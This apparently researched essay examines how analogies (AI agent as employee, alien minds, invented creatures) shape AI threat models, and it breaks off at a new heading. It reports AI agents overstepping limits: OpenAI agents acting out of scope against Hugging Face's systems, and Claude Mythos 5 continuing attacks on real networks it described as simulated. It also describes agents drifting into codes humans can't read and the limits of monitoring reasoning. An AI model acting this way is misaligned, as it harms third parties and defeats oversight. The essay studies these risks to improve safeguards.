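# Analogies from other domains as a way to understand AI minds, and whether they improve threat models

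## What is an analogy, and what can it add to a threat model?

An analogy is a comparison that highlights how two things, or two systems of things, are alike. People trying to foresee how artificial intelligence could cause harm rely heavily on analogies, because the systems that worry them most are new or do not exist yet. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* surveys the comparisons that experts, officials and the public have used. It collects 55 of them, including AI as a brain, an alien, an animal, an evolutionary process, a weapon and a substitute for human labour. According to the survey, a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That view is reasonable for the language of a policy debate but too lenient for a threat model, which contains claims that can turn out false. A threat model is an explicit account of what could cause harm, by what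 route and under what conditions, how likely the harm is, and what would prevent it.

An analogy uses a familiar thing, the source, to try to understand a less familiar one, the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants because they resemble the Earth in orbiting the sun, taking their light from it and turning on an axis. Here the Earth is the source and the other planets are the target. The mapping is the stated list of which parts and relations of the source correspond to which in the target. A disanalogy is a difference that bears on the conclusion. The thin, cold air of Mars is a disanalogy because it affects whether anything could live there, but the colour of the soil probably isn't.

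### Relations carry over, surface features need not

Dedre Gentner (1983) argued in *Structure-Mapping* that the strength of an analogy depends on which features its two sides share, not on how many. Her example compares an electric battery with a reservoir. The analogy works because both store energy and release it to power something else. Both also tend to be cylindrical, but this doesn't strengthen the analogy, and a square battery wouldn't weaken it.

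The psychologist Gentner built the theory on a distinction between attributes, which belong to a single object (the sun is yellow), and relations, which hold between objects (the planet revolves around the sun). A person who understands the old comparison of the atom with the solar system first pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron. They then leave out attributes, such as the sun's color, and carry over relations, concluding that the electron revolves around the nucleus.

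However, people don't carry over every relation. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, and these two relations have the same form, but people carry over only the one about mass. Gentner's explanation is that mass belongs to a connected system, in which mass, distance, attraction and orbit constrain one another. If the attraction weakened, the distance would grow, and if the planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would have to revolve around it. Temperature is not part of this system. Gentner called the preference for connected systems of relations "systematicity". Such systems are held together by relations between relations, the most common of which is cause.

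Systematicity also makes an analogy productive. If the connected system in the source contains something that the target so far lacks, people tend to fill the gap with what Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, calls a candidate inference. Differences also become easier to see, provided they occupy the same role in the source and the target. But candidate inferences may be false, and Gentner's 1983 paper treats their plausibility as "a separate matter" from the rules that generate them.

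An analogy with a closer structural match can be the weaker one. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests by analogy that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars is frozen, so it matches Antarctica more systematically than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago does. But freezing hinders life, so life is more plausible on ancient Mars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that examining structure alone cannot replace knowing which factors help an outcome and which prevent it.

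### What is shared, what differs and what nobody knows yet

In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse divided analogies into three parts, which makes them more useful for prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates her division by comparing a gas to a crowd of billiard balls. The positive analogy is what the two share, such as the fact that balls and molecules both have mass. The negative analogy is the known differences, such as the colour of the balls. The neutral analogy is the properties of the source that the target is not yet known to share or lack, such as the cross section with which balls scatter off one another. Research happens in the neutral analogy, because researchers can find out whether the target has each of these properties.

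Benjamin Franklin reasoned this way about lightning in 1749. He listed twelve ways in which lightning resembles the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including the colour of its light, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. He then noted that pointed metal attracts the fluid and that nobody knew whether it also attracts lightning. He proposed an experiment to find out ("Let the experiment be made") rather than treating the twelve similarities as proof.

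Hesse also asked which analogies deserve an experiment. In her view, the properties that the two domains share must have some causal connection, within the source, to the property one hopes to carry over, and the known differences must not remove that connection. The philosopher Paul Bartha later reworked these requirements into two conditions. The source must have a clear link between the known similarities and the predicted one, and there must be no critical disanalogy, meaning a known difference that breaks that link in the target.

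### An AI agent as a new employee

The target in most such comparisons is now a large language model or a product that uses one. A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. During pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or word-fragment in a text, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any document but does not reliably follow requests, so developers train it further, in a stage called post-training. They have it imitate examples of good replies. They also have it write replies or attempt whole tasks, which people, other models or automatic checks score, and they adjust the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more common. When a developer gives the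 resulting assistant passwords, software tools and permission to take many steps without asking, people usually call it an agent.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent read its customer database and send email. A threat model for this agent needs a cause of harm, such as the agent acting against its instructions. (An outsider who has stolen the agent's password would be a different cause and need a different model.) The model also needs a route, in this case emailing data from the database to an outside address as an attachment, and the conditions that leave the route open, such as broad access and no review of outgoing mail. Finally, it needs the likelihood of the harm over a stated period and the measures that would prevent it, perhaps a filter on attachments. An analogy may supply one of these parts and be no help with another.

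Companies already have long experience of giving newcomers access to their systems, so a new employee is an obvious source.

| New employee (source) | AI agent (target) | Part of the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Holds passwords to company systems | Holds credentials to the same systems | Positive |
| Works from instructions that leave gaps | Works from instructions that leave gaps | Positive |
| Earns praise and pay for measured results | Went through training that favoured high-scoring results | Positive, with reservations |
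| Is one person | May run as thousands of copies with identical parameters | Negative |
| Can lose a livelihood | Has no livelihood to lose | Negative |
| Remembers last month's work and last month's reprimand | Recalls earlier sessions only if software stores and returns a record | Negative |
| Good conduct with narrow access is evidence of good conduct with wide access | Unknown | Neutral |

The row on incentives needs the most care. An employee foresees a bonus and works towards it, whereas reward in post-training changes a model's parameters, which does not imply that the finished model wants or expects anything. The two cases are alike only in that an overseer rewards what they can measure, and so encourages conduct that satisfies the measure without serving its purpose. That similarity is enough to add one hazard to the list, which is work that looks finished but is not.

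Each known difference between employees and AI agents weakens part of a threat model borrowed from personnel management. Dismissal and prosecution deter people, so a company that relies on them needs another way to prevent misconduct by AI agents. A reprimand has no effect on an agent that will start tomorrow without any record of it, though the same lack of memory makes it harder for the agent to pursue a scheme across weeks. The easiest difference to overlook is that an agent can have many copies. Pay and training reward play the same role, so anyone who draws up a table comparing employees with AI agents will notice how they differ. Employees have no counterpart to copies, so nothing on their side of the table would bring copies to mind.

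The last row yields a prediction. Firms put newcomers on probation because they expect someone who behaves well with a little access to behave well with a lot. If the same is true of agents, those that break fewer rules with narrow access will also break fewer with wide access. A laboratory could test this by building a simulated company, giving a few dozen different agents small tasks with few permissions, counting each agent's breaches, then widening the permissions and counting again. If ranking the agents by breaches gives the same order both times, probation has some value as a safeguard for agents. Otherwise, a company that gives an agent more access because of its good record is relying on a precaution that does not work.

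Bartha's conditions show why the question is open. The link between people's early and later conduct presumably depends on a fairly stable character and on deterrents that remain after probation ends. An AI agent lacks those deterrents, and no one can determine from the comparison whether training gives it anything as stable as character across tasks unlike the ones it trained on.

### Suggesting a hazard, explaining it and supporting a probability

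The employee comparison has three possible uses in a threat model. It can suggest a hazard that no one had listed, such as theft by an insider with valid passwords. It can explain how a hazard arises, for example how vague instructions and a crude measure of success together lead to falsified work. Someone might also use it to support a probability estimate, arguing that few agents will steal data because few employees do.

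Suggesting hazards is the least demanding job for an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses in which an analogy can make a hypothesis plausible. It can give the hypothesis a degree of probability, or merely get it past an initial screening so that it merits further investigation. An analogy that suggests a hazard only has to do the second, and a bad suggestion wastes little more than the time it takes to check. Memory limits this use of analogy. Gentner reports a 2015 experiment in which Trench and Minervino asked people to argue for a course of action by comparing the situation with something else. The situations paralleled the plots of popular films the participants had seen, though they weren't told this. Seventy per cent of participants used the film when the surface details also resembled it, compared with 30 per cent when only the underlying relations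 matched. The hazards people think of for an AI agent may therefore depend more on what it looks like than on how it works.

An analogy used for explanation must meet a higher standard, because the causal links themselves must hold in the target. In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, physicists treated heat as a fluid, which helped them build a theory of how heat spreads through a solid. The analogy also implied that heat is never destroyed, but by the middle of the nineteenth century Joule and others had shown that heat converts into work. The philosopher John Norton discusses this case in *The Material Theory of Induction*, along with the argument that light, being a wave like sound, must travel through a medium. Physicists believed in that medium, the ether, until Einstein's theory of relativity undermined it. Norton adds that the standard warning against weak analogies would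 not have helped in either case, because both analogies looked strong on the evidence of the time.

These episodes show most clearly that an analogy can suggest good ideas without being a reliable basis for probabilities. The same comparison led physicists to a good theory of conduction and to a false belief about conservation. The research it inspired was valuable, but that was not a good reason to trust its next prediction. An analogy can be a useful source of ideas even if only one in ten proves worth having. When it is used to support probabilities, the other nine matter too, which is why forecasting trials score every forecast against what happened, with measures such as the Brier score (the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes; lower is better).

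Philosophers disagree about whether an analogy can make a hypothesis more probable. Hesse thought it could when the two sides share observable properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bartha objects that the facts behind an analogy are usually already known, so pointing them out adds no new evidence. On this view, an analogy can at most justify giving a hypothesis a starting probability that is not negligible. Bartha's view seems more convincing for AI agents. We already knew that agents hold passwords as employees do, so the comparison adds no evidence. A count of what agents did with those passwords would be new evidence.

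An author might pick whichever source gives a welcome number, but even an accurate figure for employees would not transfer directly to AI models. Suppose that one employee in a thousand steals data in a given year, and that each decides independently. A firm with 1,000 employees then has a chance of 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent, of at least one theft. Now replace them with 1,000 copies of one model, and suppose that all of them steal if their shared parameters contain a disposition to steal, and none do otherwise. If the chance of that disposition is also one in a thousand, the expected number of thieves is still one, but the chance of any theft falls to 0.1 per cent, and if it happens, all 1,000 copies take part. Real copies receive different tasks and inputs, so the actual risk lies somewhere between these extremes, and we can't work out where from records of employee theft.

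## In what ways might an AI system's mind be unlike a human one?

The comparison between an AI agent and a new employee left open whether training gives an agent a character as stable as a person's. People who doubt that it does often call AI systems alien. That word conflates several claims, some with good evidence and some with almost none, and each would change a different part of a threat model.

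Minds can differ from ours in more than one respect at a time, so calling a mind "unlike a human one" is uninformative unless we specify in what respect. In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed studying a space of possible designs with many gaps in it, rather than drawing one sharp line between things with minds and things without, or joining the two by a smooth scale. Murray Shanahan, a researcher in cognitive robotics, took up the idea in his essay *Conscious Exotica* (2016), where he placed animals, machines and imagined beings on a chart with one axis for human-likeness and another for the capacity for consciousness.

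In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) distinguish the main ways in which a language model might be unlike a human mind. They find that writers have used "alien" to describe a system's abilities, its goals, and ideas that people were unlikely to have. They also raise a stronger possibility, that a model uses concepts people lack altogether. A system's origin is a separate difference, though people often confuse it with the system's abilities.

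### Origin and ability

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes AI as "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step a vast number of times. The resulting system is too complex for anyone to describe fully, though developers can discover small mechanisms inside it, as neuroscientists do in a brain. Pachocki concludes that we cannot assume such a system follows human principles by default, or generalises from them as a person would.

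An AI system's mind has a different origin from a human one, but the two could still turn out similar. Birds and bats evolved wings separately, and a language model learns from text that people wrote. Because the origins differ, though, a safeguard that works on people, such as probation, needs separate evidence before anyone relies on it for an AI agent.

There is more direct evidence for uneven ability. Pierucci and colleagues recount that in September 2026 OpenAI announced that a system of about ten thousand agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the solution, called the problem "apparently settled" while its formal evaluation continued. In the same month, Pachocki listed an automated AI researcher among the things OpenAI still had to build. A human research group that had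 solved Navier–Stokes would presumably not be so far from being able to do AI research.

According to Pachocki, current training methods improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones, and companies also choose which skills to concentrate on. OpenAI believes it could make its models better at research mathematics but has prioritized other work. The gaps in a model's abilities therefore partly reflect its developer's methods and plans, and may differ from the gaps in a person's.

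This matters for any threat model that infers one ability from another. Suppose the agent with access to the customer database keeps muddling a routine calendar task. A manager might reasonably doubt that an employee who did that could get past the company's email filter. The same doubt about an agent has little basis, so the company should test directly whether the agent can get past the filter. Pachocki points out that an AI system can become very dangerous without matching people at everything, because it only needs to surpass them at enough things.

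### Goals

Claims about alien goals often combine an observation about how trained behaviour generalises with a guess about what causes it. Pachocki gives an example of such an observation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Pachocki, the agents kept to a rule against "social engineering", or manipulating people to gain access, but took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of the values they had learned elsewhere. He attributes such failures to training that works well on average but depends on which situations it happened to cover.

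People can also be scrupulous about one rule and careless about the next, so this pattern need not be inhuman. Nor does it show that the system has an inhuman goal. Pierucci and colleagues note that a system's goals may differ from what people intended and still be easy to describe in human terms. It is not yet established whether an assistant's goals belong to the human-like character that post-training selects (the persona selection model) or to an inhuman agent behind it (the masked shoggoth).

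The observation is enough to change a threat model even if the hypothesis is false. An investigator looking for an insider threat considers debts, grievances and bribes. For an AI agent, it makes more sense to ask which situations its training missed and which permissions it could use in them. If the agent did have inhuman goals, that would be worse, because nobody would know which situations to worry about.

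### Ideas that people were unlikely to have

An idea can be strange because nobody was likely to think of it, yet clear once someone has. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) built a system to look for such research ideas. They broke 16,068 papers on language models into short statements of method and grouped these into 273 recurring "idea atoms". They then trained one model to estimate which atoms plausibly belong together in a paper, and another to estimate which combinations existing groups of authors are in a position to propose. The system ranked all 3,353,896 possible sets of three atoms, favouring those that scored high on coherence and low on availability to current researchers.

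To test the method, Artiles and colleagues rebuilt every component from papers published before 2025 and checked whether the scores picked out combinations that appeared in 2025. A selection of less than 1 per cent of the candidates recovered the new combinations at 35.9 times the rate expected by chance. For strictly novel combinations, giving weight to unavailability raised recovery to 3.24 times chance. The second figure is much lower but more relevant here, and it suggests that some unlikely ideas can be found in advance.

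The study also suggests, contrary to a popular assumption, that a model left to itself has ideas that are, if anything, too close to ours. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directly for novel combinations, the models produced a less varied set than the ranking system did. Artiles and colleagues argue that language models tend to return to the fashionable parts of the literature they learned from. The strangeness came from the search procedure that people built around the model.

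Because of ideas like these, a threat model's list of hazards is probably incomplete in ways the people who wrote it won't notice. The remedy is to search more widely, because once someone has written down a hazard, such as an unlikely route by which an agent could leak data, a security team can examine it like any other.

### What a model can say about its own workings

A model may also reach an ordinary answer by an unfamiliar method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers such as 36 and 59. The model estimated the rough size of the sum and, in parallel, worked out its last digit, then combined the two results to get 95. When asked how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens.

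The addition example shows that a model's explanation can differ from its method. The model learned to explain addition from people's explanations but learned to add separately, so there was no particular reason for the two to agree. The example is much weaker evidence that the model's mind is alien, because anyone can follow the two-part method once they have heard it, and people also often misdescribe how they reached a decision.

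In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied what a model can report by looking for the internal activity that puts it in a position to say something. For each token (a word or word-fragment) in the model's vocabulary, they computed a direction in the model's internal state. Moving the state in that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, now or later, on average across a thousand prompts. They call the states that combine a few of these directions "J-space", after the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives used in the calculation.

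In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the direction for "soccer" was strongly active. When they swapped it for the direction for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They then split each of the model's fuller internal representations of various concepts into a part inside J-space and a part outside it. The inside part held only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance, yet swapping it brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the much larger outside part.

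Gurnee and colleagues compare J-space with the global workspace, a theory in neuroscience on which a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest goes unnoticed. The comparison specifies which features correspond, but there are some known differences. For example, the brain's workspace relies on signals that loop back, whereas a language model broadcasts information in a single pass through its layers. Still, suppressing J-space had much the effect the theory would predict. The model still wrote fluently and could classify text, but its accuracy fell on questions that needed two silent steps of reasoning, to near zero under the heaviest suppression. These are Anthropic's findings about its own models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

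J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activity, but there are good reasons not to treat the rest as alien. When the researchers broke the activity into simpler features, those outside J-space mostly handled syntax and bookkeeping. Their method can also identify only single-token concepts, so it splits an ordinary phrase such as "prompt injection" in two. And the model could use a familiar property without its name entering J-space. When it had to continue a story about past events, it chose past-tense words, but "past" never appeared in J-space. The word did appear as the model read the same story when it was asked directly when the events took place. Similarly, native speakers use tenses they couldn't name, and this doesn't make their grammar untranslatable.

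Safeguards that rely on a model's account of its reasoning are weaker when that account doesn't match the process behind its behaviour. Pierucci and colleagues describe cases in which Anthropic told its models they were working in a simulated network, but a set-up mistake had given them access to real companies' systems. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it had reached the real internet. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic revised its first interpretation of the incident and warned against inferring what the model "believed" from what it wrote.

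Written reasoning provides some evidence of how a model reaches its answers. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppressing J-space did much less damage to a model's performance on mathematics problems when it wrote out its steps, which suggests that the model does some of its reasoning in the writing. But Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning, partly because the models have become more capable without writing any. Anyone who lists reading an agent's reasoning as a preventive measure in a threat model should expect it to fail sometimes, and more often over time.

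### Concepts that people lack

Human concepts can describe everything discussed so far, even the surprising parts. Pierucci and colleagues ask whether a model might also use distinctions that no human concept adequately describes, which they call xeno-representations. They first argue mathematically that there are more possible distinctions than descriptions.

1. At a given point in its processing, a model's internal state is a list of numbers. Call the set of all possible states Z.
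2. A property divides the states into those that have it and those that don't, so every property corresponds to a subset of Z. "The refusal signal exceeds this threshold" picks out one such subset.
3. A description is a finite string of symbols from a fixed alphabet. We could list all possible descriptions, shortest first and alphabetically within each length, and give each a whole number.
4. Each description picks out at most one property, so the describable properties also fit on a numbered list.
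5. If Z is infinite, no numbered list can contain all of its subsets. Some properties therefore have no description.

The last step follows from a theorem of Georg Cantor. Given any numbered list of properties, we can match each number with a different state and define a new property. The first state has the new property exactly when it lacks the first property on the list, the second state has it exactly when it lacks the second, and so on. The new property differs from each property on the list for at least one state, so it cannot be on the list.

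Real networks store numbers with finite precision, so Z is finite and the strict version of the argument doesn't apply. With N states there are 2^N properties, and we could in principle describe each by listing its members, but most of the descriptions would be long. A network of ten units, each either on or off, has 1,024 states and 2^1024 properties, or about 10^308. An alphabet of 100 symbols yields only about 10^200 descriptions of up to 100 characters. Almost every property of this network is therefore too complicated to state in a sentence of that length.

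The counting argument applies to anything with enough states, even ten light switches, so it shows nothing about minds in particular. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of the properties it counts are arbitrary, and that a mathematical subset is not by itself a representation. To count as one, an internal structure must reliably track some regularity and take part in the model's computation. They say it is an empirical question whether any trained model has such a structure without a human counterpart. The counting argument allows for xeno-representations, but it is not evidence that any model contains one.

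Analogies that portray an AI system's mind as indescribable may be misleading. A real model's parameters and code fit in a computer file, and that file is a finite description of everything the model computes. Every distinction the model uses can therefore be described, though perhaps not in a way that a person could follow. What people can follow varies from person to person and changes over time. Nobody in 1800 had the concept of entropy, which students now learn in a term. When researchers fail to interpret something inside a model, they may have found a concept that humans can't have, or they may not have worked it out yet.

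### Locating a representation without understanding it

Pierucci and colleagues' more useful contribution is to separate identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers usually start with a meaning and look for a representation of it. Arditi and colleagues, for instance, looked for refusal and found a corresponding direction in models' internal states. Removing the direction made the models refuse much less, and adding it made them refuse more. Researchers could run the same kind of experiment on a structure whose meaning nobody knows.

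Suppose researchers record the internal states of the customer-database agent over thousands of tasks, and a program that looks for recurring patterns finds a direction, which they label D. The texts that activate D have no evident theme. When the researchers strengthen D on tasks they didn't use to find it, the agent emails attachments to outside addresses in 9 per cent of tasks, up from 2 per cent. Adding random directions of the same size leaves the rate at 2 per cent, and suppressing D brings it below 2. No one can say what D means, but the company now knows where it is and how it affects outgoing mail, and could raise an alarm whenever D is strong.

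Researchers need the comparison with random directions because any large disturbance might make an agent behave oddly, and they need the intervention because a pattern can accompany a behaviour without causing it. Menon and colleagues, whom Pierucci and colleagues cite, found internal features that matched interpretable aspects of the input but had little effect on the network's later computation. To make a case that D is a xeno-representation, researchers would need both a successful experiment and evidence that several good methods of interpretation give weak or conflicting accounts of D while its effects stay the same. Pierucci and colleagues report no such case, and the examples they give of xeno-representations are hypothetical.

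They explain the lack of cases by pointing out that most methods for studying models begin with categories that people supply, such as truth, sentiment or deception, and so mainly find what people can already name. This is a fair criticism of the methods, but it also means the theory fits the present evidence whether or not xeno-representations exist. Only a search of the kind described above could distinguish the two possibilities.

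If AI systems do have concepts that humans can't grasp, these would mostly affect the part of a threat model that deals with detection. Evaluators test for deception, power-seeking and other behaviour they can define beforehand, so a concept outside those categories could influence an agent's actions without any test detecting it. Messages between agents could pose a similar problem, for which there is some experimental evidence. Lee, Cho and Kiela, again cited by Pierucci and colleagues, took agents that had learned to communicate in human language and trained them further for success at a task. The agents' messages drifted away from ordinary language but remained useful to them. This shows that agents can develop a code humans can't read, which is different from having concepts humans can't grasp, but a filter that checks messages for suspicious content would have trouble with either.

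### Whether different models end up alike

Researchers disagree about whether separately trained models come to organise information in the same way. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models approach one shared statistical picture of reality as they become more capable, even when they have different objectives and kinds of data. The internal numbers of two models are not directly comparable, so tests of the hypothesis compare how the models arrange information, such as whether both represent Paris as closer to Lyon than to Lima.

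Gröger, Wen and Brbić challenged the strong form of the hypothesis. The usual measures of similarity are sensitive to model size, which alone could make large models look alike. According to Pierucci and colleagues' summary, the evidence for overall convergence became much weaker after correcting for size, but the models' close neighbours still matched. For example, two models may both place Lyon near Paris but arrange more distant concepts differently.

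Two models could resemble each other without resembling people, since they could share a distinction that no human makes. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) answer linguists who consider language models too alien to teach us about human language. They cite experiments in which researchers found hierarchical sentence structure inside models and changed the models' output by intervening on it. Some of these representations carry over from one language to another. They acknowledge that models sometimes analyse sentences wrongly and don't always generalise as people do. Their evidence supports the view that models' categories overlap substantially with human ones, at least in grammar, but leaves open what lies outside that overlap.

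Convergence would matter to a threat model even if every shared concept were familiar. A company worried that copies of one model will all misbehave together might buy agents from several developers, or have one developer's model check another's. But if separately trained models share internal structure, they may also miss some of the same things. Agreement about close neighbours is not enough to estimate how often that would happen. The company could measure it more directly by giving both models the same set of planted errors and counting how many both miss.

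## Why do people imagine new minds by altering familiar ones?

Researchers found many of the differences between AI systems and people by measuring something, such as how a model adds two numbers, rather than by imagining them beforehand. Experiments in which people invented creatures help explain why. People who try to think of something new tend to keep the structure of things they already know, a tendency the psychologist Thomas Ward called structured imagination.

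### Animals from other planets

In 1994, Ward asked people to imagine an animal living on a distant planet, then draw and describe it. *The inadvertent use of prior knowledge in a generative cognitive task* (Marsh, Ward and Landau, 1999) reports that the drawings all had sense organs, appendages for moving and handling things, and matching left and right sides. In one experiment, Ward asked for creatures beyond the participants' wildest imagination, and they still drew these features.

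Ward told other participants one feature of the animal. Those told it had feathers relied more on birds, and those told it had scales relied more on fish. People who reported thinking of birds were also more likely to give their feathered creature other birdlike properties. Ward found the same tendency in the work of science fiction writers, so lack of practice probably isn't the main cause.

*Task Demands and Generative Thinking* (Ward and Sifonis, 1997) describes an attempt to get people to imagine animals less like those on Earth. The study split 105 college students into three groups. One group invented alien animals without special instructions, and another tried to make them as wildly different from Earth animals as possible. These two groups were equally likely to draw symmetrical creatures with standard senses and appendages. Asking for wild difference mainly changed details such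 as the number of sense organs or limbs. Someone who pictures an AI system as a person who thinks a thousand times faster and never sleeps is altering a familiar mind in much the same way.

### The example that comes to mind first

According to Ward, people usually take the path of least resistance, recalling a specific example of the kind of thing they want to invent and then altering it. To test this, his group had 30 students list the first 20 animals they could think of. Another 71 invented an extraterrestrial animal and then wrote down what had influenced them. Of the inventors, 63 per cent named at least one particular Earth animal, and their creatures were rated less original than the rest.

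Excluding humans, the animals that more students had listed, and listed sooner, were also used by more inventors, with a correlation of about 0.7. Ratings of how typical each animal was had almost no correlation with its use. People therefore seem to start from whatever comes to mind most easily, even if it is a poor example of the category.

In a similar experiment on tools, most students adapted a familiar example even when it didn't fit. The researchers asked 135 students to invent a tool for an intelligent extraterrestrial species, and told about half of them that the species had no arms, legs or similar appendages. Most ordinary tools need hands, yet 72 per cent of this group reported starting from a specific Earth tool, compared with 64 per cent of the others. Only 23 per cent of their tools had handles, against 73 per cent in the other group, and 39 per cent had mouthpieces, against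 1 per cent.

People who compare an AI agent with an employee may notice that the agent has no livelihood to lose and remove the threat of dismissal from their picture. They can easily leave the rest of the employee unchanged, and so still imagine a single worker when the agent can run as thousands of copies.

Humans were an exception in the experiment on animals. Only one of the 30 students listed humans as an animal, yet 12 of the 71 inventors based their creature on a human, more than on any other animal. Ward's group suggested that "animal" normally contrasts with "human", but that on another planet the contrast is between life on Earth and life elsewhere, so humans become a possible model again. Alternatively, people may understand animals partly through their relation to humans and carry that relation over to the creatures they invent. Either way, a list of the examples people associate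 with a category can miss the one they use most. Few people would name a human as an example of software, but that is weak evidence that they don't have one in mind when they imagine what software might do.

People must do more than recall one example and alter it, because the students who mentioned no particular Earth animal drew eyes, limbs and symmetrical bodies about as often as those who did. Jern and Kemp (2013), in *A probabilistic account of exemplar and category generation*, propose that people represent categories as probability distributions over their possible members. If so, someone could give an invented animal eyes simply because most animals have them, without thinking of any particular animal. Someone could likewise avoid every obvious comparison for an AI system and still assume that it has whatever most familiar minds have.

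### What follows from calling a creature intelligent

A named trait has a stronger effect when people consider it essential to being human. Ward's group demonstrated this six years after the first creature experiments, in the study that bears most directly on AI. They had students list attributes that distinguish humans from other animals, rate how central each attribute was, and name animals that possess it. These answers allowed the researchers to separate three things that are easy to confuse:

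- how readily the idea of a human brings the attribute to mind;
- how readily the attribute brings humans to mind;
- how central people consider the attribute to be.

Other students then drew and described extraterrestrials that had to have some of these attributes. Centrality influenced the drawings most. Students made the creature's form more human when it had to be intelligent, be emotionally complex or have opposable thumbs than when the required attribute was less central or there was no requirement.

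The students apparently had some sense of which traits occur together. Asking for opposable thumbs increased the share of humanlike creatures, but asking for arms did not, even though both are equally likely to bring humans to mind. This rules out the simplest explanation, that a word like "intelligent" reminds people of humans and they draw what they are reminded of.

*Feature centrality* (1999) suggests why people might imagine these traits together. It proposes that a feature is central to a concept to the extent that other features depend on it. Whiteness matters a great deal when we decide whether to call an animal a polar bear, but it is peripheral to our idea of what a polar bear is. Much of what people believe about human beings, including speech, planning and tool use, seems to depend on intelligence, so these features seem to follow once a creature is intelligent. Similarly, people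 drawing an analogy prefer to carry over connected systems of relations.

Some of these inferences may be sound. In *Why We Might Miss Extraterrestrial Life*, Seth Shostak, who works on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, reports an argument that an intelligent life form might well need opposable thumbs and stereoscopic vision. If so, it is reasonable to expect intelligent aliens to resemble us. (He also reports the argument that the most likely alien intelligence is a machine built by less intelligent biological creatures.) But the students' drawings also became more human when the creature was emotionally complex, and it is harder to see why such a creature would need a body like ours.

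People who imagine AI systems nearly always start from intelligence, since the word is half of the name. A security team that reads "a highly intelligent agent has access to the customer database" has received the same sort of prompt as the students. With no body to draw, the team might add mental traits: a single continuous self, ambition, resentment, a fear of getting caught, and competence at every ordinary task. Their threat model would then feature a clever insider who hides a plan and waits for the right moment. It would probably not feature an agent that is excellent at finding weaknesses in software but bad at managing calendars, though such uneven ability is common in current systems.

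The experiment measured how far people projected human form, so extending the finding from bodies to motives is an inference. An inexpensive test would give two groups of security staff the same description of an agent, except that one version would call it "highly intelligent" and the other would say that it "completes long tasks with few errors". If the first group listed more hazards that presuppose a human trait, such as a grudge or a wish for freedom, that would show that the wording affects what people imagine.

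Even a clear result would not show whether those hazards were real. Unlike an extraterrestrial animal, which would have no connection with human beings, a language model learns from human writing and could acquire human traits from it. If it did, people would be right to imagine a humanlike agent, even though the word "intelligent" was a poor reason to do so.

### How much the task gives away

These experiments may suggest their own answers, since the word "animal" implies eyes and legs, and some versions of the task imply more. Birdsell (2019), in *Creative Cognition*, asked a class of English learners in Japan to describe the sensory organs and appendages of the creature they imagined, so it is no surprise that 88 per cent of the 25 completed drawings had eyes and 72 per cent had legs. It is more telling that a student who imagined a living chocolate bar gave it eyes, arms and legs.

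The remaining group in the experiment is a better check, because Ward and Sifonis asked these students for things that might live on another planet, without limiting them to animals or telling them at first to draw anything. This group departed from Earth animals more often than the other two, so the wording does matter. Still, 75 per cent came up with creatures with standard senses and appendages.

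Dennis and Little (2017), in *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation*, used unfamiliar categories instead of familiar ones. They showed students sets of four coloured blobs, said that each set formed a category, and asked for another member. Across the 113 students whose data they analysed, the most common response in every condition was to copy one of the blobs. This is only modest evidence about imagination, because copying is a sensible way to produce another member of an unexplained category. But it suggests that people stay close to the examples in front of them, even when those examples are new to them.

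Making one blob in each set very different from the other three did not by itself produce more imaginative drawings. When students also had to explain their thinking before and during the drawing, they were more likely to bring in ideas from outside the set. One student, who had apparently taken the blobs for aliens, drew a spaceship for visiting them. No group explained its thinking without seeing an odd blob, so Dennis and Little could not tell whether explanation would have worked alone.

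People may stay close to one familiar thing even when they combine two. In *How to Build a Hybrid*, Shen and Gil (2023) gave art and design students pairs of words for familiar objects and collected 356 drawings of hybrids. The students tended to give a hybrid the overall shape of one of its parents, and some shapes prevailed over others. The human shape ranked first, followed by those of a dog, a car, a knife and a tree, so a cross between a person and a tree will tend to have the outline of a person. Whether the same holds for imagined minds is unknown, but anyone who describes an AI system as part person and part corporation should check whether the description ends up being mostly of a person.

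### Starting from principles instead of examples

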